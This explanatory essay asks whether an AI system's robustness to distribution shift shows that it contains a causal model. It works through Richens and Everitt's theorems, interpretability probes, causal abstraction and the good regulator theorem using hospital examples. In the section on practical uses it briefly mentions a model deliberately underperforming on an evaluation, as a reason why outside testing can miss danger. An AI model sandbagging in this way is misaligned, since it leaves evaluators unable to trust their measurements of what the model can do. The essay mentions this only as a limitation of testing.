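# Can robustness under distribution shift serve as evidence of internal causal structure?

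## The question and the terms it needs

A machine-learning system learns from one body of data and then works on another. Researchers call a difference between the two a distribution shift, and they call a system robust if it keeps performing well across such shifts. Robustness matters in practice because hospitals, roads and markets change. People also cite it as evidence in a debate about what these systems learn. They argue that a system that had learned only the correlations in its training data should fail once those correlations change, so one that keeps succeeding must have learned the causes behind them and must therefore contain some model of those causes.

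Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, illustrate the idea with a doctor who sorts patients by risk and then moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The treatment may have cured some diseases and caused side effects, and the doctor cannot try out random decisions on the new patients. To keep deciding well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. Richens and Everitt hold that a medical AI with the same ability must have learned a similarly accurate causal model. Suppose a hospital's AI system does keep choosing good treatments from ward to ward. What can we infer from that success about the system's internal structure?

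### Causes, interventions and shifts

A causal graph records which variables influence which, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Take two variables on the hospital ward, infection and fever, with an arrow from infection to fever, and some invented numbers: 60 percent of patients have an infection, and fever appears in 90 percent of the infected and 10 percent of the rest. The graph and the probabilities together give the chance of any combination of values, by multiplying one factor per variable:

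P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the direct causes of vᵢ. This much is ordinary statistics, but the graph becomes a causal model when it also predicts the effects of outside interventions.

An intervention changes the mechanism of one variable and leaves the others unchanged. The notation do(X = x) means setting X to the value x. To compute the result, one deletes the factor for X from the product and keeps the rest. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the example that seeing smoke makes a fire more likely, but making smoke with a smoke machine does not. Similarly, a patient without a fever on the ordinary ward has about a 14 percent chance of infection. If nurses give everyone a drug that suppresses fever, the absence of fever carries no information about infection, and the chance goes back to 60 percent.

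The same ward statistics also fit a graph with the arrow reversed, in which fever causes infection. Observing the ordinary ward would never distinguish the two graphs, but they predict different effects of the drug. If fever caused infection, suppressing every fever would lower the infection rate to 14 percent.

Moving to the drugged ward is a distribution shift that can be described as an intervention. Richens and Everitt list others: moving objects in an image, adding noise to an input, and changing the starting conditions of a control task. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats each shift as an intervention on a causal model, so that a planner with incomplete information can evaluate a course of action under a specified shift.

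Some shifts do not fit the description. A specialist clinic may see only patients whom other doctors failed to cure. This is selection bias, which changes which patients enter the records but not the mechanisms in any patient. A hospital that adopts a new blood test changes the list of variables. Richens and Everitt set both cases aside as shifts that interventions do not naturally capture. However, they also observe that mixtures of interventions, each applied with some probability, can produce any distribution over a fixed list of variables. A selected group of patients could therefore have the same distribution as a group that received interventions, even though different causal processes produced the two.

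### Policies, regret and robustness

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action from what it observes and what it is told. On the ordinary ward, a good policy is to treat only the patients with fever, which is the right decision for 90 percent of patients. On the drugged ward nobody has a fever, so the same policy treats nobody and is right for 40 percent. The best available policy there is to treat everyone, which is right for 60 percent. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best possible policy in the same environment, so the fever policy has a regret of 20 points on the drugged ward. A policy can therefore have low regret and still make many wrong decisions, if the environment allows nothing better.

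In Richens and Everitt's setting, the system receives a description of the shift and may change its policy in response. They chose this setting because adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge needed for the easier task is also needed for the harder one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same setting. It defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies, and calls the agent robustly capable if the policy is optimal under every shift. Its example is a system that uses weather reports to answer questions about the weather. After a shift in the wind measurement, a robustly capable agent stops relying on a report of "no wind" and answers from the prior probability of wind or from what the remaining measurements imply.

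Optimal performance under *every* shift is an idealisation, so any actual claim of robustness has to name the shifts it covers. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for testing networks that plan by predicting what will happen next, shows how much the choice of shifts matters. On Push-T, a task that involves pushing a block into place, one network's plans succeeded 52 percent of the time after a change to the agent's shape, 18 percent after a change to its size and 8 percent after a change to its colour. Another network's plans succeeded 18 percent of the time after the colour change and 4 percent after the size change, so neither network could be described simply as robust to visual changes.

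The ward example illustrates the basic argument from robustness to causes. A system that switches to treating everyone when told about the fever drug makes the best choice if infection causes fever, whereas treating nobody would be best if fever caused infection. An observer who knows what counts as a good outcome can therefore infer the direction of causation from the system's choice, without examining its internals. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that low regret across a large enough family of interventions is enough to recover an approximate causal model from the policy.

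### Activations and probes

A neural network computes its output in a series of steps, and the intermediate values are called its activations. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write that networks learn algorithms of a kind, with different parts carrying out different steps. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those steps.

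Interpretability researchers often use probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. To probe the hospital system for infection, a researcher would run it on many patients whose infection status is known, record the activations, and train a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict infection from those activations. If the classifier works on new patients, the activations carry information about infection.

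Whether the network uses that information is a separate question, and Sharkey and colleagues advise using probes only to generate hypotheses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe how a network could contain information without using it. Suppose a layer's activations are split into two blocks, and one holds a perfect record of the world while all later layers read only the other. A probe on the first block succeeds, even though the record has no effect on the output. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) also distinguishes information that is observable in activations from information that the network causally uses.

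To test for use, researchers intervene on the activations by overwriting some of them during a computation, then check whether the output changes as expected. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict the next character of product reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether a review was positive. When experimenters fixed that neuron at zero, the network continued reviews negatively, and when they fixed it at one, the network continued them positively.

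Even this supports less than people often conclude from it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of a chatbot refusing harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusal shows that refusal is decodable at that layer. If changing the activations produces a refusal, that shows the change has this effect under the tested conditions. Neither result establishes that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold on new kinds of prompt. When they annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that about half could be read as asserting more than the method behind them supports. They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings, which is a fair reason to define the terms here.

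### What "internal causal structure" can mean

The phrase covers three different claims about the hospital system, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the system's policy determines a causal model of the ward, so an outside observer who can query the policy could compute the model, whatever the system's internals look like. Richens and Everitt call a robust policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model in this sense. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that pursue goals with many steps. "Contain" should be read in the same sense, because their method recovers a model of the environment from the policy without examining the activations. They add that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model in any particular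 way, such as for planning.

A stronger claim is that the network represents a causal model, meaning that someone could read the model from the activations and that the network uses it to produce its output. Li and colleagues' criteria address this kind of claim. They deliberately chose criteria that look at internals rather than performance, because a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and they see little use in saying that such a program has a model of the game. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use three conditions from the philosophy of representation. An internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state could also get the property wrong.

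A network can represent the *variables* of a causal model without representing the model itself. Li and colleagues' definition concerns the current state of the world, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. A hospital network might hold one readable and used value for infection and another for fever, but nothing that corresponds to the causal arrow between them. Finding the two values would show that the network represents the patient's current state, but not that it could predict what a fever drug does.

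The most demanding claim concerns the network's own mechanism. It holds that the steps of the computation mirror the causal graph, so that one part of the network stands in for each variable and the parts affect one another as the variables do. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, supply the mathematics for claims of this type. The central condition compares a detailed system L, such as a network, with a simpler causal model H. It requires a translation τ from the states of L to the states of H, and a translation ω between their interventions, such that

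τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in the permitted set. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the simple model.

Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a network that has learned to classify whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The simple model, H, has one variable for each pair and a third that compares them. Researchers could not match groups of neurons directly to these variables, but they found a match after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer. H is an algorithm for the task, and the definition does not require it to be a causal graph of anything outside the network. Supporting a claim that a network mirrors *the world* also requires comparing H with the world.

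That further comparison is easy to skip because the word "causal" applies to both the network and the world. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the standard view that a network is itself a causal model, with the computation graph as its causal graph. On this view, every network has internal causal structure, even an untrained one that outputs noise. The two structures can also run in opposite directions. Infection causes fever, but a diagnostic network estimates infection from fever, so inside the network the influence runs from symptom to disease. An experimenter who overwrites an activation and changes the diagnosis has learned about the network's causal structure, but needs to do more work to draw any conclusion about the causal structure of disease.

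### The thermostat

A thermostat is simple enough to test against all three claims. It turns its output on when the room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough. With a heater attached, this keeps the room warm. Levine asks what happens if someone wires the output to an air conditioner instead. When the temperature drops, the thermostat switches the air conditioner on, and the room gets colder still. Levine argues that an agent that kept succeeding across such rewirings would need a model of what each mechanism does.

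The thermostat's policy does not determine such a model. It makes the same choice whether the wire leads to a heater or a cooler, so an observer who queried it under both arrangements would learn nothing about what the output does to the room. (Strictly, the device falls outside Richens and Everitt's theorem, which assumes that a decision does not alter the environment variables that decide its score. It illustrates the idea and is not an instance of it.)

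In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature and closes a switch. The strip meets the three conditions for representing the temperature, because its bend carries information about the temperature, the device uses that information, and a candle held nearby would make it wrong. But no part of the device carries information about how the heater affects the room, so the thermostat represents one variable and no causal relation.

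The thermostat has a mechanism, a short causal chain from temperature to strip to switch. This chain does not mirror the one in the room, which runs from the switch to the heater to the temperature.

With an added selector marked "heat" and "cool" that reverses its rule, the device has low regret under both wirings, and its choices reveal whether the output warms or cools the room. Inside the device, only the selector's position differs between the two wirings. It is hard to say whether this counts as a small causal model or a table with two entries, and the same difficulty arises with systems that are much harder to inspect.

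### The argument and its two uses

The reasoning from robustness to internal structure can now be set out in three premises.

1. A system with low regret under every intervention in a wide family has a policy that determines a causal model of its environment.
2. If a system's policy determines a causal model, the system also represents that model internally.
3. Feasible tests can show that a given system is robust enough for premise 1 to apply.

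If all three hold, a hospital could test its system on suitable wards and conclude that the network represents the causes of illness.

Premise 1 is a mathematical claim, which the theorem of Richens and Everitt supports under stated conditions. Premise 2 infers something about the activations from the policy. The theorem does not justify that inference because, as Levine remarks, it leaves open how the agent represents the extracted model, or whether it does so at all. Premise 3 concerns what testers can do. The theorem assumes low regret under all mixtures of a broad class of interventions on the environment's variables, including variables the system never observes, but a hospital can test the system in only a handful of wards. Even if all three premises hold, they support only a conclusion about what the network represents. Showing that the network's mechanism mirrors the graph would need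 a separate argument.

A result can also be evidence without being proof. Passing a test is evidence that a system has a causal model to the extent that a system without one would probably have failed. The strength of this evidence therefore depends largely on how many other ways there are to pass. For example, a system might use a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data and fails only under shifts that the testers did not try.

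Two practical questions depend on the argument. The first is whether robustness tests can replace interpretability. Testing a system from outside is often easier than examining its internals, and Richens and colleagues point out that their extraction method works even when nobody outside the developer can see the activations. If behaviour were enough to determine what a system represents, a regulator would not need to look inside the network. But Sharkey and colleagues warn that input-output testing may miss dangerous behaviour, for instance when a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation.

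The other is whether robustness tests can validate interpretability. Suppose a researcher has probed the hospital network and claims to have found its model of infection and fever. A network that uses such a model should cope with the drug when tested on the drugged ward. But a good score there supports the researcher's claim only if a network without the model would do worse, and the score does not establish that.

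## The proof that a robust agent's choices determine a causal model

According to Premise 1, a policy determines a causal model if it has low regret under a wide family of interventions. Richens and Everitt prove this with a procedure in which an observer describes a series of altered environments to the agent, notes the points where its choice changes, and calculates the model from those points. The proof would be the same for a neural network, a lookup table or a committee of doctors, so it concerns what the policy determines, not what a network represents.

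### The decision problem

The proof uses a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with two extra nodes. The decision node, D, is the variable the agent controls through its policy. The utility node, U, is the score, which depends on the decision and on some of the environment's variables. The agent need not observe all of the environment's variables, but the diagram must include every common cause of these variables, so that no omitted factor makes two of them correlate. Each variable has a finite number of values.

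Suppose a hospital system has to choose one of two treatments for everyone on a ward. Let X = 1 if a patient has a certain infection, and Y = 1 if the patient has a catheter. Treatment A is an antibiotic that scores 1 when X = 1 and 0 otherwise. Treatment B always scores 0.6. The system doesn't observe either variable. An outside observer wants to find out whether catheters cause the infection.

The shifts in the theorem are *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value with some function of that value, such as a constant, the old value plus a fixed amount, or the opposite value for a yes-or-no variable. Richens and Everitt chose this class because local interventions are possible under every graph, while some more general interventions are possible only under certain graphs. For example, catheters cannot be made to depend on infection if infection already depends on catheters,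 because the two would form a loop. An observer who does not yet know the graph could not tell whether such an intervention was possible.

The family also includes mixtures of these interventions, and masking, which hides some of the agent's usual observations. An outbreak that infects a random 30 percent of patients is a mixture, because it sets X to 1 with probability 0.3 and leaves X unchanged with probability 0.7.

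The theorem needs four more conditions.

- The agent knows which intervention is in force, or works it out well enough to keep its regret low.
- The observer knows the utility function. This is an assumption about how testers measure regret, and it does not require the agent to have any particular motive.
- The decision does not change the environment variables that feed into the score. The hospital example satisfies this if the score depends on whether the patient was infected when treatment began. Steering a car does not satisfy it, because each turn of the wheel changes the position that determines later scores. Richens and Everitt say that this condition mainly simplifies the proofs, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) cites later work by Ceriscioli and Mohan that extends the result to sequential decisions.
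- The best policy depends on the environment. If the antibiotic scored 0.7 for every patient, a system that always prescribed it would have zero regret on every ward without any information about infection.

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 covers agents with zero regret. For almost all decision problems that meet the conditions, the agent's policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables that influence the utility.

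The theorem covers variables that influence the score only indirectly, such as a cause of a cause. It also covers causes that the agent never observes, because a shift in a hidden cause can change which decision is best. A symptom with no effect on the outcome counts too if the agent uses it to choose a treatment. The theorem does not cover variables with no influence on the score, such as the colour of the ward's walls.

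Theorem 2 allows mistakes. If the regret is at most δ under every intervention in the family, the policies determine an approximate model. Its probabilities P′ differ from the true probabilities P by a bounded amount:

|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ)

The error bound γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph may lack some arrows for weak influences, but it contains no false ones.

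Theorem 3 shows, in the other direction, that someone who has the true causal model can calculate an optimal policy for any utility function over its variables, under any intervention that changes a variable's mechanism. If the model is slightly wrong, the calculated policy has regret proportional to the error. Together, Theorems 2 and 3 show that low regret across these shifts is equivalent, in terms of information, to an approximate causal model. Theorem 3 covers only what can be calculated from the model, so it does not imply that a system containing one will use it well.

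The words "almost all" exclude some finely tuned environments. In Richens and Everitt's example, X influences Y, the utility is D + Y, and X changes only the variance of Y. Changing X makes the outcome more or less variable but leaves its average alone. An agent that maximises the average has no reason to respond, so its choices carry no information about X. (In this example Y adds the same amount to every option, so the choices carry no information about Y either.)

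Such exceptions require the probabilities and scores to satisfy an exact equation, which has zero chance of happening if those numbers are drawn at random from a smooth distribution. This assumption is reasonable for disease rates, but less convincing for environments that people have designed with exact symmetries, such as games.

### How a switch in treatment gives a probability

On the ward, the observer starts by asking about a hypothetical ward where every patient has a catheter, which is the intervention do(Y = 1). Let p be the unknown infection rate there. The observer then adds an outbreak that sets X to 1 with probability *a* and otherwise leaves it alone. The antibiotic now has an expected score of

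a + (1 − a)p

and treatment B still scores 0.6. With no outbreak, the optimal system chooses B if p is below 0.6. With *a* close to 1, it chooses the antibiotic. Somewhere in between it switches, at the point where a + (1 − a)p = 0.6.

Suppose the switch comes at a = 0.2. Then 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.6, so p = 0.5. The observer has learned that half of the patients would be infected if everyone had a catheter, without seeing any patient's infection status.

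The observer repeats the exercise for a ward where nobody has a catheter, do(Y = 0), and finds the switch at a = 0.5. Now 0.5 + 0.5p = 0.6, so p = 0.2. Giving every patient a catheter raises the infection rate from 20 to 50 percent, so Y influences X.

If infection led to catheters instead, putting catheters in or taking them out would not affect the infection rate, and the switch would come at the same place on both wards. The same would be true if a third factor, such as age, caused both catheter use and infection. The observer can therefore use the system's choices to tell these two cases from the one where catheters cause infection, even though each choice is only "A" or "B".

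The calculation requires knowing the score. A switch at a = 0.2 implies p = 0.5 if treatment B scores 0.6, but p = 0.25 if it scores 0.4. More generally, Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a model with a goal.

### From one probability to the whole graph

The general method also compares two interventions. Let Δ(σ) be the expected advantage of one decision over another under the intervention σ. The observer applies σ with probability q and a second intervention, σ′, with probability 1 − q. The advantage under the mixture changes in a straight line as q changes, and the agent switches where it reaches zero:

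qΔ(σ) + (1 − q)Δ(σ′) = 0

The observer picks a σ′ that fixes every variable, so Δ(σ′) follows from the utility function and only Δ(σ) is unknown. In the hospital example, σ gives everyone a catheter, and σ′ also gives everyone the infection. The antibiotic's advantage under σ′ is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The switch at a = 0.2 corresponds to q = 0.8, so the advantage under σ is −0.1, which again gives an infection rate of 0.5.

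This method needs a σ′ under which a different decision is best. The fourth condition guarantees that such a σ′ exists, because it rules out any decision that is best in every possible state of the environment.

To find the direct causes of a variable, the observer fixes all the others and measures the probability of the one left free. The observer then changes the fixed variables one at a time. If changing one changes the probability, there is an arrow from it to the free variable. Fixing everything else blocks indirect routes. If catheters caused infection only by causing an injury, changing the catheters while holding the injury fixed would have no effect on infection.

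The observer starts with the variables that directly affect the score and works backwards. After learning how catheters affect infection, the observer can find out how common catheters are on the ordinary ward. This time the outbreak spreads while the catheters stay as they are. Suppose the switch comes at about a = 0.38, which implies an infection rate of 35 percent. If c is the proportion of patients with catheters, then 0.5c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.35, so c = 0.5. Each step uses the probabilities already found to solve for one more. For variables that matter only because the agent observes them, the observer leaves a single observation unmasked and works backwards from it in the same way.

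### When the agent makes mistakes

An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 can switch too early or too late. On the ward where everyone has a catheter, the antibiotic's true expected score is 0.5 + 0.5a. The agent can prescribe the antibiotic as soon as this score reaches 0.55, at a = 0.1, or stay with treatment B until the score reaches 0.65, at a = 0.3. An observer who treated the switch as exact would infer a p from about 0.56 to 0.43. On the ward without catheters, the agent could switch at an a from about 0.44 to 0.56, giving a p from about 0.29 to 0.09.

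The observer does not know the true values but can calculate a range for each from the regret bound. The antibiotic's expected score is at least 0.55 when the agent chooses it and at most 0.65 when the agent chooses B. If the agent switches at 0.2 and 0.5, the infection rate is between 0.44 and 0.56 with catheters and between 0.10 and 0.30 without. These ranges do not overlap, so the causal model must include an arrow from catheters to infection.

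With different mistakes, the switches might come at 0.3 and 0.44, giving ranges of 0.36 to 0.50 and 0.20 to 0.38. These ranges overlap slightly, so the observer would have to leave the arrow out even though it exists. This is why the graph in Theorem 2 can be incomplete but has no false arrows. Weak influences are the easiest to miss. If catheters raised the infection rate only from 45 to 50 percent, a regret of 0.05 could easily hide the effect.

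How much a given regret matters depends on how much the options differ in score. Suppose the antibiotic scored 0.65 for infected patients and 0.55 for the others, while treatment B still scored 0.6. Then no choice on any ward could score more than 0.05 below the best one. A system that chose at random would meet the regret bound, and we could learn nothing about infection from its choices. The exact theorem excludes only environments where a variable has no effect on the relevant averages, but environments where the effect is small cause similar problems when the agent is imperfect.

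Richens and Everitt tested how well the method tolerates mistakes on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, X and Y, a choice between two decisions, and random probabilities and scores. Whether X caused Y or Y caused X was also random. They suggest thinking of the variables as two unobservable diseases that drugs can cure, and of the decision as a doctor's choice of whether to prescribe a painkiller. An observer would cure one disease or the other and watch how the doctor's prescribing changed.

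The simulated agent chose the best decision unless both decisions satisfied the regret bound, in which case it chose at random. The bound was a fraction of the difference in expected score between the two decisions before any shift. When it was 30 percent of that difference, the procedure still found the correct direction of causation in about 90 percent of environments, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The errors appeared to grow less than proportionally with the regret.

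The procedure is therefore useful even with fairly error-prone agents, at least in very small environments. But the agents in this simulation were formulas with the right answer built in and random mistakes added. The simulation included no trained networks, so it cannot show whether training produces agents with low enough regret, or what such agents contain.

### What observation alone cannot supply

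Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy sorts questions into three levels. Association questions, such as how common infection is among patients with catheters, can be answered from observation. Intervention questions are about what would happen if someone changed something, for example by giving every patient a catheter. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened to a particular patient under different circumstances.

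Richens and Everitt compare their result with the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, which states that, in almost all environments, observations alone cannot answer every question about interventions. The ordinary ward's records on catheters and infection fit either direction of causation, as with infection and fever, no matter how many patients they cover.

Theorem 1 shows that the optimal policies under all these shifts are enough to answer every question about interventions on the variables that influence the utility. This is surprising because each policy records only which decision is best and doesn't directly describe how the hidden variables affect one another. But the observer can ask about any mixture and so find exactly where the best decision switches, which gives a number that no single choice contains.

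The causal hierarchy theorem and Richens and Everitt's theorem do not imply each other. The causal hierarchy theorem concerns the limits of observational data for answering every causal question, whereas an agent only needs to make good decisions, which might have required much less. Earlier work on transferring knowledge between environments showed when causal knowledge is necessary, but it assumed that learners rely only on assumptions in the form of causal graphs. Neural networks can exploit many other regularities. Richens and Everitt argue that restricting agents to causal assumptions would amount to assuming the conclusion, so their proof doesn't restrict how the agent arrives at its policies.

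This generality affects what "learned" can mean in the paper's title. Suppose the hospital retrains its system on every new ward by trying both treatments and keeping the better one. The resulting policies would still determine the causal model, but much of the information would come from the new wards, and the system need not have had it beforehand. We can conclude that an agent already has the causal information only if it adapts without retraining, using its existing knowledge and a description of the change.

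The theorem also limits what training can achieve. If a learning method produces low-regret policies for all of these shifts, the causal model must be recoverable from the data and assumptions the method uses. A system that learned only from the ordinary ward's records could not reliably adapt to changes in catheter use, because those records fit both directions of causation. It would need further data or an assumption that rules out one direction. Richens and Everitt note that even unlabelled data from the shifted environments can help in some cases.

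An agent's choices do not determine the third level of the hierarchy, counterfactuals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, places Richens and Everitt's theorems at the level of interventions. In the catheter example, the infection rate is 50 percent with catheters and 20 percent without, but these rates do not determine what share of the infected catheter patients would have escaped infection without one. The share could be anywhere from 60 percent, if everyone who would be infected without a catheter would also be infected with one, to 100 percent, if none of them would. So even if an agent chooses perfectly under every intervention, its policy does not determine which patients the catheter harmed.

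### The good regulator theorem

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anything that regulates a complex system well must model that system. They thought the result would apply to the brain, which regulates the body's chances of survival, and would give neurology a theoretical foundation. People still cite the title as a slogan, but the theorem proves much less than the title claims.

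In their setup, the state of a system, S, and the action of a regulator, R, together produce an outcome, Z. The regulator is successful if the outcome is as predictable as possible, which they measure by its entropy. Suppose the best possible regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could then make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the response that leads to the more common one, so it was not the best possible regulator after all. Every response that an optimal regulator makes to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it might as well stick to one of them. The simplest optimal regulator is one that does so, which makes its action a function of the state:

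R = h(S)

This is all that "model" means in the theorem. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) points out that h could be the identity function, so a regulator that just copied its input would count as a model of any system, however complex. By this standard the thermostat is a model of the room, because its switch position is a function of the temperature.

The proof has two other gaps. It gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so the regulator doesn't have to infer it. It also covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that others, which they describe as unnecessarily complex, may be equally successful without being models.

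Wentworth later tried to rescue the slogan by adding conditions under which a regulator has to store something more like a model. The regulator must receive information in two stages and store as little as possible, and the later information must be able to determine which of many different tasks it faces. Under these conditions, the regulator has to store exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, in some encoding. This is a stronger claim about what the regulator stores, but it concerns the system's state, not the effects of intervening on the system.

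In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently with what it senses. These beliefs may be trivial, which is how they account for simple robots that perform tasks with no apparent model. The model also depends partly on how the observer chooses to interpret the regulator.

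Richens and Everitt present their result as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. It improves on the theorem mainly by requiring the agent to do well in many altered environments. A regulator with a single fixed response to each state would fail as soon as an intervention changed which response was best. The observer also recovers a model in the ordinary scientific sense, with a graph and probabilities that predict the effects of interventions. Richens and colleagues draw the same contrast in their later work on agents with many-step goals, where they deny that a deterministic policy is by itself meaningful evidence of a model.

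### How many interventions the theorem requires

The stronger conclusion depends on a very large family of tests. A yes-or-no variable has four local interventions: set it to yes, set it to no, reverse it, or leave it alone. With two variables there are 16 combinations, and with ten there are more than a million. The theorem requires low regret under every combination, under every mixture of them, and with various observations masked. There are infinitely many mixtures, because the probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1. As Nayebi notes, the regret bound applies to the worst case, so good average performance does not satisfy it.

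The proof itself uses only part of this family. If the observer knows nothing about the graph in advance, finding the direct causes of one variable can mean fixing the others in every possible combination. For n yes-or-no variables, that requires up to

n × 2ⁿ⁻¹

switching points. Two variables need four, ten need 5,120, and twenty need more than ten million. Finding each switching point takes several questions. With a perfectly consistent agent, the observer can halve the range of possible values each time, so seven questions are enough to locate a switch to within 0.01. Knowing that each variable has only a few direct causes would reduce the total considerably.

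Asking these questions could take little effort, since the observer only has to describe each ward to the system and record its choice. Checking that the choices are good is harder, because measuring regret requires knowing the best choice, which on the catheter ward depends on the infection rate p. If the tester already knew p, the procedure would be unnecessary. Otherwise, the tester would have to create the ward and compare the treatments there, or find some other reason to trust the system's choices. The theorem assumes low regret and does not provide a way to check it.

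Richens and Everitt expect that an agent with low regret on a smaller set of shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. Their theorems do not specify how much a given set of tests would reveal. The theorems also assume that the observer has exact access to the policy, whereas a real tester sees a limited number of choices, some of them random. Levine lists how many such tests would be enough as an open problem, and suggests starting with environments with just two variables.

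## How far the result extends to weaker agents and richer environments

Richens and Everitt's theorem covers an agent whose decisions do not affect the environment and whose regret stays low under every intervention in an infinite family. Few real systems fit that description. Later papers relax the assumptions one or two at a time, but often recover less of the environment. Nearly all of this work concerns what an outside observer could compute from an agent's choices. The exception is a theorem about memory, which constrains internal states, though only abstractly.

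### Decisions that change the environment

Most real decisions affect an agent's score by changing other variables in the environment, which is called mediation. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that agents that adapt to distribution shifts must have learned a causal model in this case too. Their example is a robot that moves around an industrial plant, uses tools and transforms products.

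The method still looks for the point where the agent's choice switches. A workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, works through a small case. An agent's decision D influences a variable B, and the observer wants to know whether B in turn influences A. All three take the values 0 and 1, and the agent scores a point when D equals A. The observer first describes an environment where an outside intervention holds B at 0. This cuts the only possible route from the decision to A, so what remains is the kind of problem that the original theorem covers. The agent chooses 0. The observer then applies this intervention with probability q, and otherwise sets A to 1, and finds that the agent switches at q = 5/7. If x is the unknown chance that A is 0 when B is 0, the two decisions score equally when

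qx = q(1 − x) + (1 − q)

which gives x = 0.7. With B held at 1, the same procedure gives 0.1, so B influences A.

In this version, however, the observer must already know which variables the agent observes, which ones the decision directly affects, what else directly affects those, and all the arrows among them, as well as the probabilities for the decision's direct effects. For example, an agent might control a garden sprinkler. It knows the month, which influences the chance of rain, and it earns a reward for wet grass but pays for water. The observer starts with the whole graph and the chance that the sprinkler wets the grass, and learns from the agent's choices only how likely rain is in each month. In a larger environment the observer would learn more, including the decision's indirect effects, but would still need to know its direct effects beforehand. Those direct effects are often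 what a hospital most wants to learn.

The method also queries an agent whose policy is exactly optimal under every shift. A shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), describes the case of agents with some regret as work in progress. But querying one optimal agent is enough even when several agents share an environment, because an observer who recovers the model from that agent can calculate the best policies for the rest.

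### New goals in an unchanged environment

Giving a system new tasks is often easier than altering its environment. Richens and colleagues work out what follows if an agent can pursue many goals in a single, unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Here, a model of the environment is a list of these transition probabilities.

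A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving every goal of depth n or less is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance for that goal.

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot has to push through a heavy door that does not always open. The observer has it push the door ten times and lets it choose between two goals: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. Each goal begins with a different first move, so the observer can see which one the robot has picked. If r is 10, the first goal is certain to succeed, and as r gets smaller the second becomes easier. Suppose the robot always picks the likelier goal, and it switches from the first to the second when r drops below 7. Then the median number of openings in ten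 pushes is seven, so the probability that the door opens on any one push is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow the range.

For an agent that makes mistakes, Richens and colleagues prove that the recovered probability P̂ is close to the true probability P:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.2, the fraction is 0.5 / (50 × 0.8) = 0.0125, so the error is at most about 0.11. The same bound would hold even for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 if it could handle goals of depth 401. Such an agent can often pick the worse of two goals, but it cannot pick one that is almost impossible when the other is easy. When the goals involve hundreds of pushes, nearly every value of r makes one of them almost impossible.

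Rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.01 and the other numbers stay at 51 and 0.2, the error bound is about 0.022, more than twice P. It might therefore be impossible to tell from the policy that the event can happen at all. A robot could do well on long errands even if its choices carried no information about a door that jams once in a hundred tries.

The argument requires agents that pursue goals of more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only pursues goals it must achieve with its next move, even an optimal policy sets no useful limit on the transition probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If one door opens 90 percent of the time and another 30 percent, it pushes the first, and it would do the same if the figures were 60 and 50. The size of the probabilities matters only when the agent has to compare plans of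 several steps.

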